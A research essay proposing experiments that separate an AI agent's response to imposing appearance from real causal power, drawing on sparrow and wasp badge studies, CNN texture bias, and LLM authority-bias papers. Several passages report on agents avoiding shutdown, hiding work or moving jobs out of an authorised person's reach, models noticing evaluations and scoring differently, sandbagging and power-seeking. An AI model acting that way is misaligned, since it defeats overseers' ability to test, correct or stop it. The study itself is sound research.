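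Models also copy human impressions imperfectly. In Raj and colleagues' study, the models linked people described as "mafia" with influence, which makes sense. But they also chose them as honest more often than as dishonest, by 31 percentage points, an impression few people would share.

It is harder to tell an inherited heuristic from good reasoning when the cue is a title or a source, because these cues are often informative. Vijjini and colleagues compared Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B before and after training on human preferences, and found that the effect of rank on persuasion hardly changed. They suggest that the effect comes mainly from pre-training. But both versions of each model had already been fine-tuned on example answers, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pre-training from those of that fine-tuning.

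The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested only on the trivia questions. Gürkan and colleagues' study of faces used models from about two years earlier, and no study described here repeats it on the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may respond less to appearance. In Kolli and colleagues' study, Gemma 4's answers about status and appearance shifted 42% less than Gemma 3's, though similar cues affected both models.

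### Why expertise, rank and physical threat need separate tests

Suppose the agent in the machine room gets three messages. A professor of statistics writes that its method is wrong. A vice-president orders it to stop. A very large man threatens to unplug it. The professor's expertise is a reason to recheck the method, but it doesn't give the professor the right to stop the job. The vice-president may have that right even without knowing anything about statistics. The man's threat is a reason to save a copy and call security, but not to believe him about the method or accept his orders.

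A single score for "response to authority" would mix up these cases. An agent could score high by believing experts, which is often sensible, or by giving in to threats, which usually isn't. The experiments also give no reason to expect a model's response to one cue to predict its response to another. Grok 4.20 followed the verified source and almost ignored the expert user. When the researchers removed GPT-OSS's pattern of activity linked to verified sources, its agreement with a wrong source fell by 77.5 percentage points, while its agreement with a wrong user rose by 8.4.

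Experiments on cited sources found effects of tens of percentage points, while experiments on rank, which used conversations between fictional characters, found effects of a few points. The studies of physical threat show that models can describe who looks aggressive, but none tests whether an agent would answer a large man before an administrator.

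## Tests that separate causal power from an imposing appearance

A cue-decoupling test checks whether an agent responds to imposingness or to causal power by varying the two independently, so that every combination is equally common. Records of the agent's ordinary work would not show this, because appearance and power usually go together. Suppose that in some company 90% of the people with grand titles can stop the agent's job and 90% of the people without them can't. An agent that watched only titles and an agent that watched only permissions would differ in how they treated just one person in ten. In the test, they would differ on half of the people, those who are either imposing but powerless or powerful but unimpressive.

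### Painted sparrows

Biologists have long tested whether animals respond to a rival's badge or to its real fighting ability. The simplest test changes the badge and leaves the ability alone. Stanford University's *Bird Badges* describes how a researcher named Rohwer dyed pale first-year Harris's sparrows to give them the dark heads and bibs of adults. Undyed birds of the same age avoided them at first, and the dyed birds then began to dominate. Dye is unlikely to make a bird a better fighter, so the new appearance must have started the change. In other experiments, however, many dyed subordinates failed to rise in rank because established birds kept challenging them.

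Fugle and Rothstein, in *Experiments on the Control of Deceptive Signals of Status in White-crowned Sparrows*, looked for punishment of this kind and found none. They painted the brown crowns of young females black and white, like those of adult males, and released the birds into two wild flocks in California. The disguised females won 11 of 31 encounters with other young birds, while young females with a natural appearance won 4 of 52. Both groups lost every encounter with adults. Adults attacked the disguised birds about as often as expected by chance, and other young birds attacked them less often than expected.

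The effect of a badge also depends on what rivals already know about each other. In *Manipulating badges of status only fools strangers* (2018), Chaine, Shizuka and colleagues put pairs of hungry golden-crowned sparrows with crown patches of similar size in an aviary with one feeding tray. They had enlarged one bird's patch and given the other bird a sham treatment. When the birds came from different places, 53 of 62 pairs had a clear winner, and the bird with the enlarged patch won 49 of those contests. When the birds had probably lived in the same flock, 27 of 60 pairs had a clear winner, and the bird with the enlarged patch won 14.

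With 27 results, the true rate among familiar birds could be between about 34% and 69%, so the badge could still have a modest effect among them, but not one as large as among strangers. We would expect the same from the calculation for the guard's permission record, since appearance adds little to good direct evidence. An AI agent might similarly respond to a grand title on an unknown account but ignore it on an account it had dealt with for months. A test that used only new accounts would miss this.

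Correlations in the wild are less dependable than these experiments. In one population of tree sparrows, researchers found that males with larger black bibs won more fights, but found no such link in females. About 15 years later, *Fighting ability, personality and melanin signalling in free-living Eurasian tree sparrows* reported the opposite pattern in the same population.

### Wasps with the wrong face

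The sparrow experiments varied only appearance, but paper wasps provide a precedent for varying both appearance and power. Queens with more broken black patterns on their faces tend to be more dominant, and the pattern takes few resources to produce. In one early experiment, described in Live Science's *Nobody Messes with Black Belts of the Insect World*, researchers painted the faces of dead wasps, which could look imposing but had no power, then set them on sugar cubes and watched whether live wasps would approach.

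Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, worked with live queens. They painted some faces to look more dominant and gave some queens a hormone-like chemical that makes them behave more dominantly. Queens that missed either treatment got a sham version of it. Each treated queen then spent two hours with an untreated stranger of the same size. In 81 trials, the four groups fared as follows:

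| What the researchers raised | Aggression from the rival | Dominance between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low | Usually settled and stable |
| Face only | Higher than in any other group | More likely to reverse |
| Behaviour only | Low | More often unsettled after two hours |
| Face and behaviour | Low | Usually settled and stable |

Painting a dominant face on a queen provoked extra attacks only when her behavior did not match it. If the researchers had only painted faces, they would have concluded that a dominant face provokes attacks regardless of behavior. Statisticians call this an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Tibbetts and Izzo suggest that a wasp that looks strong but acts weak gives its rival a reason to keep fighting, because the rival might win a higher rank than the face would suggest.

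A test with trivial stakes could exaggerate how much an AI agent relies on titles in serious decisions. In short contests over something of little value, wasps judge a rival by its facial markings, accurate or not, and they test the rival only when more depends on the result. An AI agent might similarly trust a title when deciding which message to read first but check permissions before abandoning a three-week job.

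### A cat with an elephant's skin

Computer vision researchers have also set cues against each other. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier, on a photograph of a cat whose surface had been replaced with the texture of elephant skin. A standard network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and cat was not among the three most probable labels. People tended to classify such images by shape. The same type of network learned to use shape when trained on images with altered textures, so the preference for texture came at least partly from the training images.

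Later researchers questioned whether the test was fair. The elephant texture filled the whole picture, including the background, while the cat's shape occupied only part of it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that when researchers replaced the background with white and then gradually restored it, the network's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount of background texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the supposed texture cue also contained colours and pieces of outline.

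The criticism does not fully overturn the original result. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), a network trained on labelled images still relied mainly on texture as the background faded, and it chose shape only slightly more often than texture at the most extreme setting. A network of the same design trained without labels chose shape nearly every time once the background was gone.

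The machine-room test could go wrong in the same way. If the "Supreme Director" fills the channel with capitals while the administrator's permissions appear once in a long file, an agent may follow the title only because it takes up more of the text. Experimenters should first present the title and the permissions separately and adjust them until the agent notices each about equally often. Even then, putting the two cues in conflict shows only which one the agent follows at those strengths. Testing all four combinations of the cues also shows how much each contributes.

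*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested whether models that read screenshots of news articles trust the outlet or the evidence. The study paired well-known and disreputable outlets with well-sourced and poorly sourced versions of the same facts, in all four combinations, and kept the versions within 8% of each other in length. In the model studied most closely, the outlet had about 1.8 times as much influence as the evidence. Across seven models, a named author, claims of authority in the text and the page layout did not override the evidence.

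But the researchers measured credibility by asking whether the page was a credible, trustworthy news source, which is largely a question about the outlet. A sensible reader might call a good newspaper credible even after reading a weak article in it. Similarly, asking the agent "How important is this person?" would invite it to report the person's rank, so it would be better to ask who could change the result of the job.

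### Senior and junior language models

Barkett set an assigned status against real differences between language models. In the film-review experiment, ratings ran from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive), and any move of more than 0.01 toward the partner's rating counted as deference. The stronger model was GPT-4.1-nano and the weaker one GPT-3.5-turbo. Each of the six conditions had about 500 trials:

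| Pair | Assigned status | Deference by first model | Deference by second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
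| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | No information | 75.8% | 75.4% |

Status clearly affected how often identical models deferred to each other. When the models differed in capability, the weaker one deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its status, and when status contradicted capability, both models deferred about equally. Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh status, perhaps because the models have some sense of which of them is better.

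The table offers little support for that explanation. When the two models had equal status, the stronger one deferred almost as often as the weaker one, but it should have deferred less often if it had detected that it was more capable. The prompts described the partner's education and experience but did not name the partner's model, so each model would have had to infer the other's ability from a single film rating.

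How deference was counted may explain more. A model can move toward its partner only if their first ratings differ, and two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do. Suppose the copies of GPT-4.1-nano gave identical ratings in 44% of trials. A deference rate of 42.5% over all trials would then equal a rate of 76% among the trials where deference was possible, about the same as when GPT-4.1-nano worked with GPT-3.5-turbo. Counting only trials with a disagreement would test this. The experiment also never paired GPT-3.5-turbo with a copy of itself, so it does not rule out that GPT-3.5-turbo is unresponsive to assigned roles.

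The status cue was also close to an instruction, so a junior model that gave way was partly doing as it was told. In a pilot that gave only credentials and expertise, the gap between partners was 6 percentage points and not statistically significant. The 35-point gap appeared after Barkett called one model the senior expert and team leader and stated whose judgment took precedence.

The main limitation for the machine-room question is that neither partner had any power over the other. Skill at rating film reviews is a reason to trust a partner's rating, but it did not let that partner stop or help the other's work. Both models were also small and old by late 2026, and came from the same developer.

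When the two partners were different models, the senior role cut the stronger model's deference from 76% to 37% but did not make the weaker partner more deferential. *Belief in Authority* (2026) reports something similar from conversations in which the researchers held the content constant and changed only the role labels. Models in authoritative roles kept their positions, while the others were flexible. Giving the tested agent a grand title could therefore change its deference for reasons unrelated to how imposing anyone else is.

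### Four people in the machine room

A fuller test would vary what a person can do to the agent's job. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built much of what such a test needs. Their simulated company workflows have explicit roles, policies and permissions, and log every message and tool use. They study authority bias in reviews, among other risks, and researchers can vary conditions such as authority relations and deadlines while keeping the underlying risk the same.

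In the machine-room version, one person messages the agent partway through its three-week job. That person either can or can't stop the job, and is either tall and loud or small and quiet. In the text version, a grand title and capital letters replace height and volume. Every person has the same neutral job description, because the words "guard" and "administrator" would suggest who has power.

The agent also needs a reason to pay attention to power. As in the earlier example, a person with power will stop the job with probability 0.2. Stopping it loses 100 units of work, or 10 if the agent has saved a copy, which takes 5 units. Knowing that person's plans is worth 4 units, and opening their schedule takes 1. A person without power can't affect the job, so their schedule is worth nothing to the agent. The agent must be able to save a copy, because otherwise it couldn't act on what it learned,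 and even a sensible agent would seem indifferent to power.

Let the attention score be the percentage of trials in which the agent opens the person's schedule before continuing. An ideal agent would score 100 for both people with power and 0 for both people without it. Suppose that a real agent produces these scores instead:

| | Imposing | Unimposing |
|---|---|---|
| Can stop the job | 80 | 60 |
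| Cannot stop the job | 35 | 15 |

Power raises the score by 80 − 35 = 45 among imposing people and by 60 − 15 = 45 among unimposing people. The power effect is the average of the two, 45. Imposingness raises the score by 80 − 60 = 20 among people with power and by 35 − 15 = 20 among people without it, so the average imposingness effect is 20. The interaction is the difference between those last two figures, 20 − 20 = 0, which means this agent gives imposing people the same extra attention whether or not they have power.

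The extra attention leads to losses. When a person has power, the agent loses 4 units on average if it looks (3 from the job and 1 for opening the schedule) and 7 if it doesn't look and saves a copy to be safe. With the scores above, it loses 4.6 on average when the powerful person is imposing and 5.2 when that person is quiet, because it overlooks the quiet one more often. It also wastes 0.35 on the imposing person without power and 0.15 on the unimposing one. Calculating losses is useful because a strong response to a cue is not necessarily a good decision. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) gives this caution about its own measurements.

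The figures 45 and 20 do not show that power generally matters more than twice as much as appearance to this agent. A louder voice or a smaller possible loss could change the ratio, just as more background texture changed the network's answers about the cat.

Estimating the interaction also takes far more data than estimating the main effects. With 100 independent trials in each condition, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the imposingness effect and 17 for the interaction, so the true interaction could be fairly large even if the measured one were 0. Reducing the interaction's margin to 5 points would take about 1,160 trials in each condition. Those trials would need to use different messages, because the result for a single message might depend on that message.

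### Three outcomes to measure

The attention score covers only information-gathering. Researchers can calculate it from the record of which files the agent opens, without asking the agent anything. They could also note whose message the agent reads first and how long it spends on each person.

Researchers could measure perceived threat by asking how likely each person is to cause a loss, from 0 to 100. They should ask a fresh copy of the agent, because the question itself might make the agent wary. The correct answers are 20 for the people with power and 0 for the others. Models' stated impressions of users can differ from what their internal activity reveals, so researchers should also count precautions, such as saving a copy, hiding work or moving the job to another server. They should count moving the job out of an authorised person's reach separately from saving a copy, because the first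 is a safety failure and the second is reasonable caution.

A test of deference requires a disagreement between the agent and the person. Each person could recommend the same statistical method, which the agent's own analysis has shown to be slightly worse, and the researchers would record how often the agent switches to it. They should first measure how often it switches after an unsigned recommendation, because it may change its mind for reasons unrelated to the person. Another version could use two equally good methods, much as *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses equally plausible conflicting facts so that the content of a claim doesn't decide the result.

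An authorised order to stop belongs in a separate test. An agent should obey such an order, and if it obeyed the quiet administrator less readily than the loud one, it would have a problem that the statistics question could not reveal.

A sensible agent's information-gathering and threat ratings should follow power, while its choice of method should follow neither power nor appearance. Suppose that the agent with attention scores of 80, 60, 35 and 15 adopts the worse method in 40% of trials when the other agent is imposing and 20% when it is not, regardless of the other agent's power. Imposingness then raises both outcomes by 20 points, while power raises attention by 45 points and has no effect on method. Averaging the outcomes into one score would hide that the agent's attention depends mostly on power, while only appearance affects its choice of method.

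### Keeping appearance from becoming evidence

An imposingness effect is a mistake only if appearance gives the agent no useful information. The test's instructions should therefore state exactly which commands each person can give, and the agent should have good reason to believe those instructions. Even an ideal reasoner gave appearance a weight of 0.06 in the earlier calculation, where the permission record was good but imperfect.

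Appearance can also be evidence of intent. Someone who shouts for an immediate reply may be more likely to stop the job than someone who posts a calm notice. The instructions should therefore say that both people with power have the same 0.2 probability of stopping the job, and the messages should contain no threats.

Researchers could check afterwards whether the agent knows who can stop the job. They should report the results with and without the trials where it gets this wrong. If a loud voice makes the agent believe the guard has power, excluding those trials would remove part of the effect they are looking for.

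If a human administrator gives way to loud people, a loud guard gains real influence. The simulation should therefore leave such people out and have software enforce the permissions. Chaine and colleagues similarly excluded bystanders by testing each pair of sparrows alone, whereas the disguised birds in Fugle and Rothstein's experiments lived among flockmates that could react to them.

Some of the most powerful things in a data centre are not individual people. One condition could include a scheduled script that runs every Friday and has a 0.2 chance of stopping the job, depending on a setting that the agent can read for 1 unit. Another could include a committee that can cancel the project by majority vote, although no member can do so alone. The agent has as much reason to read the script's setting or the committee's agenda as to open the quiet administrator's schedule. If it scored 60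 for the administrator but 25 for the script, it would be responding to people as well as to power, and the four main conditions would not show this.

Small differences in wording between messages can add other cues. The notes in *Authority Bias in Language Models* ranged from "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y" to "According to the verified source, it is X". The second note cites a more authoritative source, but it also sounds more certain and omits the correct answer, Y. The machine-room test should avoid such differences and use many names, titles and messages, each appearing equally often with powerful and powerless agents.

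Tone and title may also have separate effects. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a workplace chat in which four sources give conflicting estimates. The researchers varied how one source presented its estimate, how the chat described the authority figure and how many others agreed with that source. A similar experiment that varied title and tone independently would show whether the "Supreme Director" is effective because of its grand title, its commanding tone or the combination.

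An agent may suspect that it is being tested, because a "Supreme Director" with no permissions looks like something a researcher made up. It may then investigate everyone carefully in order to do well. The risk is greatest in the two conditions where appearance and power disagree, because they look the strangest. Suppose 30% of agents become suspicious in those conditions and always open the schedule. The score for the quiet person with power would rise from 60 to 72, and the score for the loud person without power from 35 to 54.5. The interaction between appearance and power would change from 0 to −31.5, even though the agents' ordinary response to each had not changed.

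An agent may be less likely to suspect a test if the mismatch between status and power is believable. A vice-president of sales usually has no access to servers, while a contractor with a forgettable account name may have access to many. Researchers could place messages from these people among dozens of routine ones, read the agent's visible reasoning for signs of suspicion, and ask it at the end whether the situation seemed real. These checks would not be conclusive, because an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it, and the final question may suggest the idea. If the results were similar in realistic and obviously artificial versions, suspicion would be less likely to explain them.

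### Reading the possible results

Different agents could produce very different patterns of attention scores:

| Pattern | Powerful, imposing | Powerful, unimposing | Powerless, imposing | Powerless, unimposing | Power effect | Imposingness effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power only | 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Appearance only | 70 | 20 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Both needed | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
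| Mismatches | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Everyone | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A "power only" result would show that the agent can set appearance aside when somebody tells it who has power, but not what it does when it has to find out for itself. Researchers could repeat the test without stating the permissions, but appearance would then be legitimate evidence of power, and they would have to compare the weight the agent gives it with the weight an ideal reasoner would. A power effect also doesn't show whether the agent worked out that power matters or learned it from people. It isn't a sign of hostility either, since a diligent agent would also open a schedule.

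If the agent responds only to appearance, the check on its understanding is needed to explain why. An agent that correctly says the guard can't stop the job but still opens his schedule is probably following a habit. If it thinks he can, it has either misread the instructions or let his appearance override them.

The agent that needs both cues would overlook the quiet administrator, who can end the job without attracting notice, as often as it overlooks people with no power at all. Its average effects of 30 and 30 hide this by making it look moderately sensitive to power. Anyone reporting such a test should therefore publish all four scores.

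An agent drawn to mismatches between appearance and permissions shows no average effect of either one, but it responds strongly to how they are combined. It may be checking people who show a mismatch, much as wasps test a rival whose face doesn't match her behaviour, or it may suspect an experiment. The realistic version of the test would help to tell these explanations apart.

We would learn little about either cue from scores of 95 in every condition, because opening a schedule may be so easy that the agent always does it. If opening one took 3 units instead of 1, the agent would still have reason to check powerful people, whose plans are worth 4, but checking everyone would use up more units. If the scores stayed at 95, the agent would be wasting work on people who can't affect its job, but not because of their appearance.

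## How to tell whether such attention was inherited or derived

If an agent passed the four-condition test by watching only the people who can stop its job, it might have worked out that their plans affect it, or it might have copied the many people in its training text who keep track of whoever can fire them.

Researchers have explained similar behaviour in different ways. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes agents in a simulated world that acted to survive without being told to, and attributes this to survival habits in human text. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that such behaviour can be a side effect of pursuing goals competently. Either explanation would fit an agent that avoids shutdown.

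### What the attention depends on

Finding where the idea first appeared would not show whether the attention was inherited or derived, because human text contains instrumental reasoning as well as deference. A model may have read in a management handbook that you should find out who can cancel your project, and then used this advice to identify the administrator. The advice came from people, but the model still had to apply it to the administrator's permissions and its own job. Almost everything a language model concludes can be traced to something in human text, so by that standard almost all its attention would be inherited.

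Origin is better defined by what the behaviour depends on. Attention is derived to the extent that it changes with the AI's goals and its beliefs about who can affect those goals. It is inherited to the extent that it depends on human examples or human-like drives and persists when it no longer helps the AI.

Suppose an agent opens the administrator's schedule in 80% of trials when her plans are worth knowing, and an ordinary account's schedule in 10%. Experimenters then add free automatic backups, so her plans no longer matter, and the agent opens her schedule in 30% of trials. Of the original 70-point difference, 50 points depended on the usefulness of the information and 20 did not.

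Those 20 points could be inherited, but they could also be a habit from reinforcement learning. If checking her schedule earned rewards for long enough, the agent might keep doing it without having copied anyone. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the training as well as the incentives.

### Seven tests

The table gives the predictions for an agent whose attention is entirely inherited or entirely derived. Researchers have run some of these tests, but mostly on related behaviour.

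| Test | If attention is inherited | If attention is derived | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make attention to the powerful agent useless | It continues | It falls to the level for ordinary accounts | Done with a useless object, proposed for people |
| Change the agent's goal | It stays on the same people | It moves to whoever affects the new goal | Related test done on goals, proposed for attention |
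| Use a form of power with no human counterpart | The agent overlooks it | The agent watches it once it understands it | Proposed |
| Compare a model before and after reinforcement learning | It is present before and changes little | It grows where it helps | Done for reasoning about graders and oversight |
| Remove or alter training data | It changes with the human examples | It survives if the agent can still reason about power | Done for harmful choices, proposed for attention |
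| Train agents with no human data | It does not appear | It appears where it helps | Done in games |
| Compare models of increasing capability | It keeps following human cues | It follows causal power more closely | Partly done for rank in conversations |

### Changing the incentives or the goal

The backups are a better test than taking away the administrator's access. If she lost her access, an agent that had copied people's interest in the powerful might ignore her too. With backups, she is as powerful as before, but the agent no longer benefits from watching her.

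Psychologists use similar changes to separate habits from goal-directed actions. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with a drug that caused nausea and returned the animals to the lever. Animals without extensive training pressed less, so their pressing depended on what they expected to get. They couldn't have learned the lever's new value by pressing it, because no reward arrived during the test. Experimenters should likewise look at the agent's first choices after the backups appear, before it can learn from the results.

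Longer training can turn animals' actions into habits, but Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) note in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that researchers have struggled to reproduce this in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if a manipulation is too weak to stop people wanting the reward, they may seem to be acting from habit. Likewise, an agent that doubts the backups work still has a reason to check the schedule, so experimenters should first let it restore a file from them.

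The closest test on a language model comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always collected the key. With no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward it. The agent made few mistakes, so these moves were only about 2% of all its moves.

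The researchers suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a language model can make something like the key-hoarding mistake that Thorstad considered unlikely. But the prompt explained what the key symbol meant, which may have made the key seem important. Testing the agent with an unfamiliar object that opened the door would help show whether the association came from training.

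To change the goal, experimenters could cancel the three-week job and ask the agent to find spare computing time, which only the technician can provide. Derived attention should then move from the administrator to the technician. The new goal should be given in a new session, because an agent can keep pursuing an old goal within the same session. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that spent part of a simulation on an instrumental task before their goal changed. The longer they spent on that task, the further the goals they stated at the end had drifted from the one they were supposed to pursue. If attention stayed on the administrator for this reason, it would come from the agent's recent work and not from human text.

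Experimenters also need to know that the agent would notice the technician if it had a clear reason to. *SysAdmin* (2026) includes a similar check. Models sought power in only 1.82% of its system-administration tasks, but they readily did so when the researchers explicitly directed them toward instrumental goals, so the low rate was not simply a failure of the test to detect power-seeking.

### Power that no human has had

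Some kinds of power have no obvious human form. Suppose a program with no title, voice or administrator badge changes a shared counter every hour, and an agent's job stops whenever the counter lands on a multiple of seven. If the agent's attention is derived, it should start checking the counter once it has worked out the rule, whereas an agent that only copied people's attention to one another would have little reason to.

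Anything experimenters describe in words may resemble something in the training text. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) suggests asking models from other developers to predict the result, both for a person and for a model given the same text. If the predictions are right, the experiment can't show whether the result came from the process it was meant to reveal or from the model continuing a familiar kind of writing.

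Schulz and Scheuber tried this on an earlier study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it then read a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes in a person. Schulz and Scheuber also reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None had ruled out extrapolation from training text.

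In the machine room, experimenters could leave the power undescribed and let the agent work out the counter's role from the logs after losing work several times. The agent would then have less text to continue in a familiar way. But if it missed the pattern, the experimenters would have to check whether it had understood the rule before concluding that its attention was inherited.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

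A grader has causal power over a model in training because the grader's scores determine which behaviour becomes more common. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They looked for reasoning about graders and oversight that were not part of the scenario.

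In tests of whether the model behaved as its developers intended, the share of cases where it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, although the training did not include those tests. In one test, reasoning about evaluation increased during training when the model was told that scoring above a threshold would block its release, but not when it was told that scoring below the threshold would block it.

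The reasoning depended on the incentive, which suggests that it was partly derived. But the first version also resembles a well-known kind of safety test, in which a model has a reason to underperform on purpose, so the model may have recognised the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say it may be hard to tell whether models reason about oversight as an end in itself or as a means. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, disputes their reading of the transcripts.

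Attention that first appears after reinforcement learning could still have come from human text. Schulz and Scheuber point out that rewards can bring out a character that a model learned in pre-training. After researchers rewarded one model for giving incorrect advice, it began to mention rule-breaking characters from the internet more often in its reasoning. Experimenters could test for this by telling an otherwise identical model that never received the rewards to play such a character, then checking whether it showed the same attention.

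Researchers could also take a copy of the model from before training and give it a written description of the rewards that the trained model received. If the copy watched the administrator as closely as the trained model did, the description would be enough to produce the behaviour. If it watched less closely, but had shown on another task that it could use such a description, the training would have added something that the description did not.

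### Changing what the model reads

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of training text directly. They trained language models from scratch on different collections of text, then gave them scenarios with two possible actions. The harmful action would help with many goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often the models chose it before any post-training:

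| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the text, and covered the scenarios in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. A model guessing at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so 45% is weak evidence that the ordinary model had worked out the advantages of that action. The lower rates show that the choices depended heavily on what the models had read about AI.

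This influence may not extend to what agents do. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up in which researchers trained a larger, more advanced model on 230,000 of these stories and then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The stories still affected its answers to similar questions. But on tests that involved carrying out tasks as an agent, models trained on good stories, bad stories or neither had similar average scores. The researchers added the stories after pre-training, so the stories may have had a weaker effect than in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

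A test of attention could use the same method. Researchers could add stories in which people with grand titles have no power and quiet technicians decide everything, then see whether the model still answers the "Supreme Director" first. Deleting every scene of human deference would be harder, and might remove knowledge the model needs to reason about power. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, because when Itzhak and colleagues changed only the random settings used in fine-tuning, some bias scores went from near zero to much higher.

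### No human data and more capable models

Agents have learned Generals.io and Chicken without human examples, so reward alone can teach a system to track an opponent or yield to particular individuals. Language models may have learned to do so in a different way. A fairer comparison would put a language model and an agent trained without human data in the same machine room. If only the language model responded to titles that had no effect on the job, human text would be the likely source of that response.

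More capable models should be better at working out who can affect their goals, so if their attention is derived, it should follow causal power more closely. Rank has a smaller effect on persuasion in larger Llama and Qwen models, which fits this prediction. But larger models may also be better at imitating careful people, or at recognising that a "Supreme Director" with no permissions is part of a test. Comparing models of different capability is therefore more useful when their incentives are also changed. An agent that is only better at imitation should keep checking the schedule after the backups appear, unless it has learned that careful people would stop.

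### What internal measurements add

Measurements inside a system can separate explanations that predict the same behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber describe an example from animal research. Animals given electric shocks they can't escape later fail to escape shocks they could avoid. For decades, researchers thought the animals had learned that their actions made no difference. Another possibility was that passivity is the default, and that animals learn to suppress it when they have control.

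Both explanations fitted the behaviour until researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats could stop the shocks. In a new task the next day, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control. This supported the second explanation, because if passivity came only from learning that actions were useless, silencing that region should have made no difference.

Researchers could intervene in an agent in a similar way. They could identify one pattern of activity that represents a person's ability to stop the job and another that represents a commanding tone, then suppress each in turn. If the agent stopped opening the administrator's schedule only when they suppressed the first, its attention would depend on her power. They would still have to change the goal or the training data to find out how that dependence arose.

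### Authority signals inside three models

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, July 2026) examines the internals of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice medical questions with a hint that someone thought a particular wrong answer was correct. That person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

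The models accepted the wrong answer more often when the person suggesting it was more senior. The physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma on questions they had answered correctly without a hint. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect. The paper compares these figures with a baseline of about 60%, but the baseline should be 100% on questions selected this way, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

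A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers converted the activity at each layer into provisional answers and found the layer where the physician's answer overtook the correct one. This happened about halfway through Llama, at layer 17, and proportionally later in the other two models, at layer 28 in Gemma and layer 29 in Qwen.

Joswin and colleagues also trained probes on prompts without hints to read the correct answer from the models' activity. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5%, while guessing would give 25%. The researchers conclude that the hint had overwritten the correct answer. But on questions the model originally got right, the correct answer was also the one it was about to give, so the probes may have learned to read the upcoming answer instead. If so, their drop in accuracy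 shows only that the model's answer had changed.

Asking for written reasoning recovered the correct answer only some of the time. The paper gives examples of failures but no recovery rate. In one failure, Gemma correctly worked out how untreated diabetes would affect a patient's urine, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted its reasoning.

The prompts never ranked the four people, so the models must have learned the ranking in training. This alone doesn't make their deference inherited, because a physician's title is evidence on a medical question. The people in the hints also had no power over the models' work. The experiment shows where a title changes an answer, but it did not vary the models' goals or training.

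Wang and colleagues found that expertise had little effect, at most about 4%, but they described people's competence in general terms, such as being able to work independently. Joswin and colleagues think models respond much more to titles with recognised social standing. If so, the models may have copied human respect for rank. However, Wang and colleagues also had people state their own expertise and often paired them with subjects unrelated to it, so titles may not explain the difference. A direct test could have a physician with a poor record disagree with a student who had been right 95% of the time.

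### Fear and desperation

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, and found a typical pattern of activity for each emotion. The "afraid" pattern was active, for example, when a user wrote that someone was breaking into their apartment.

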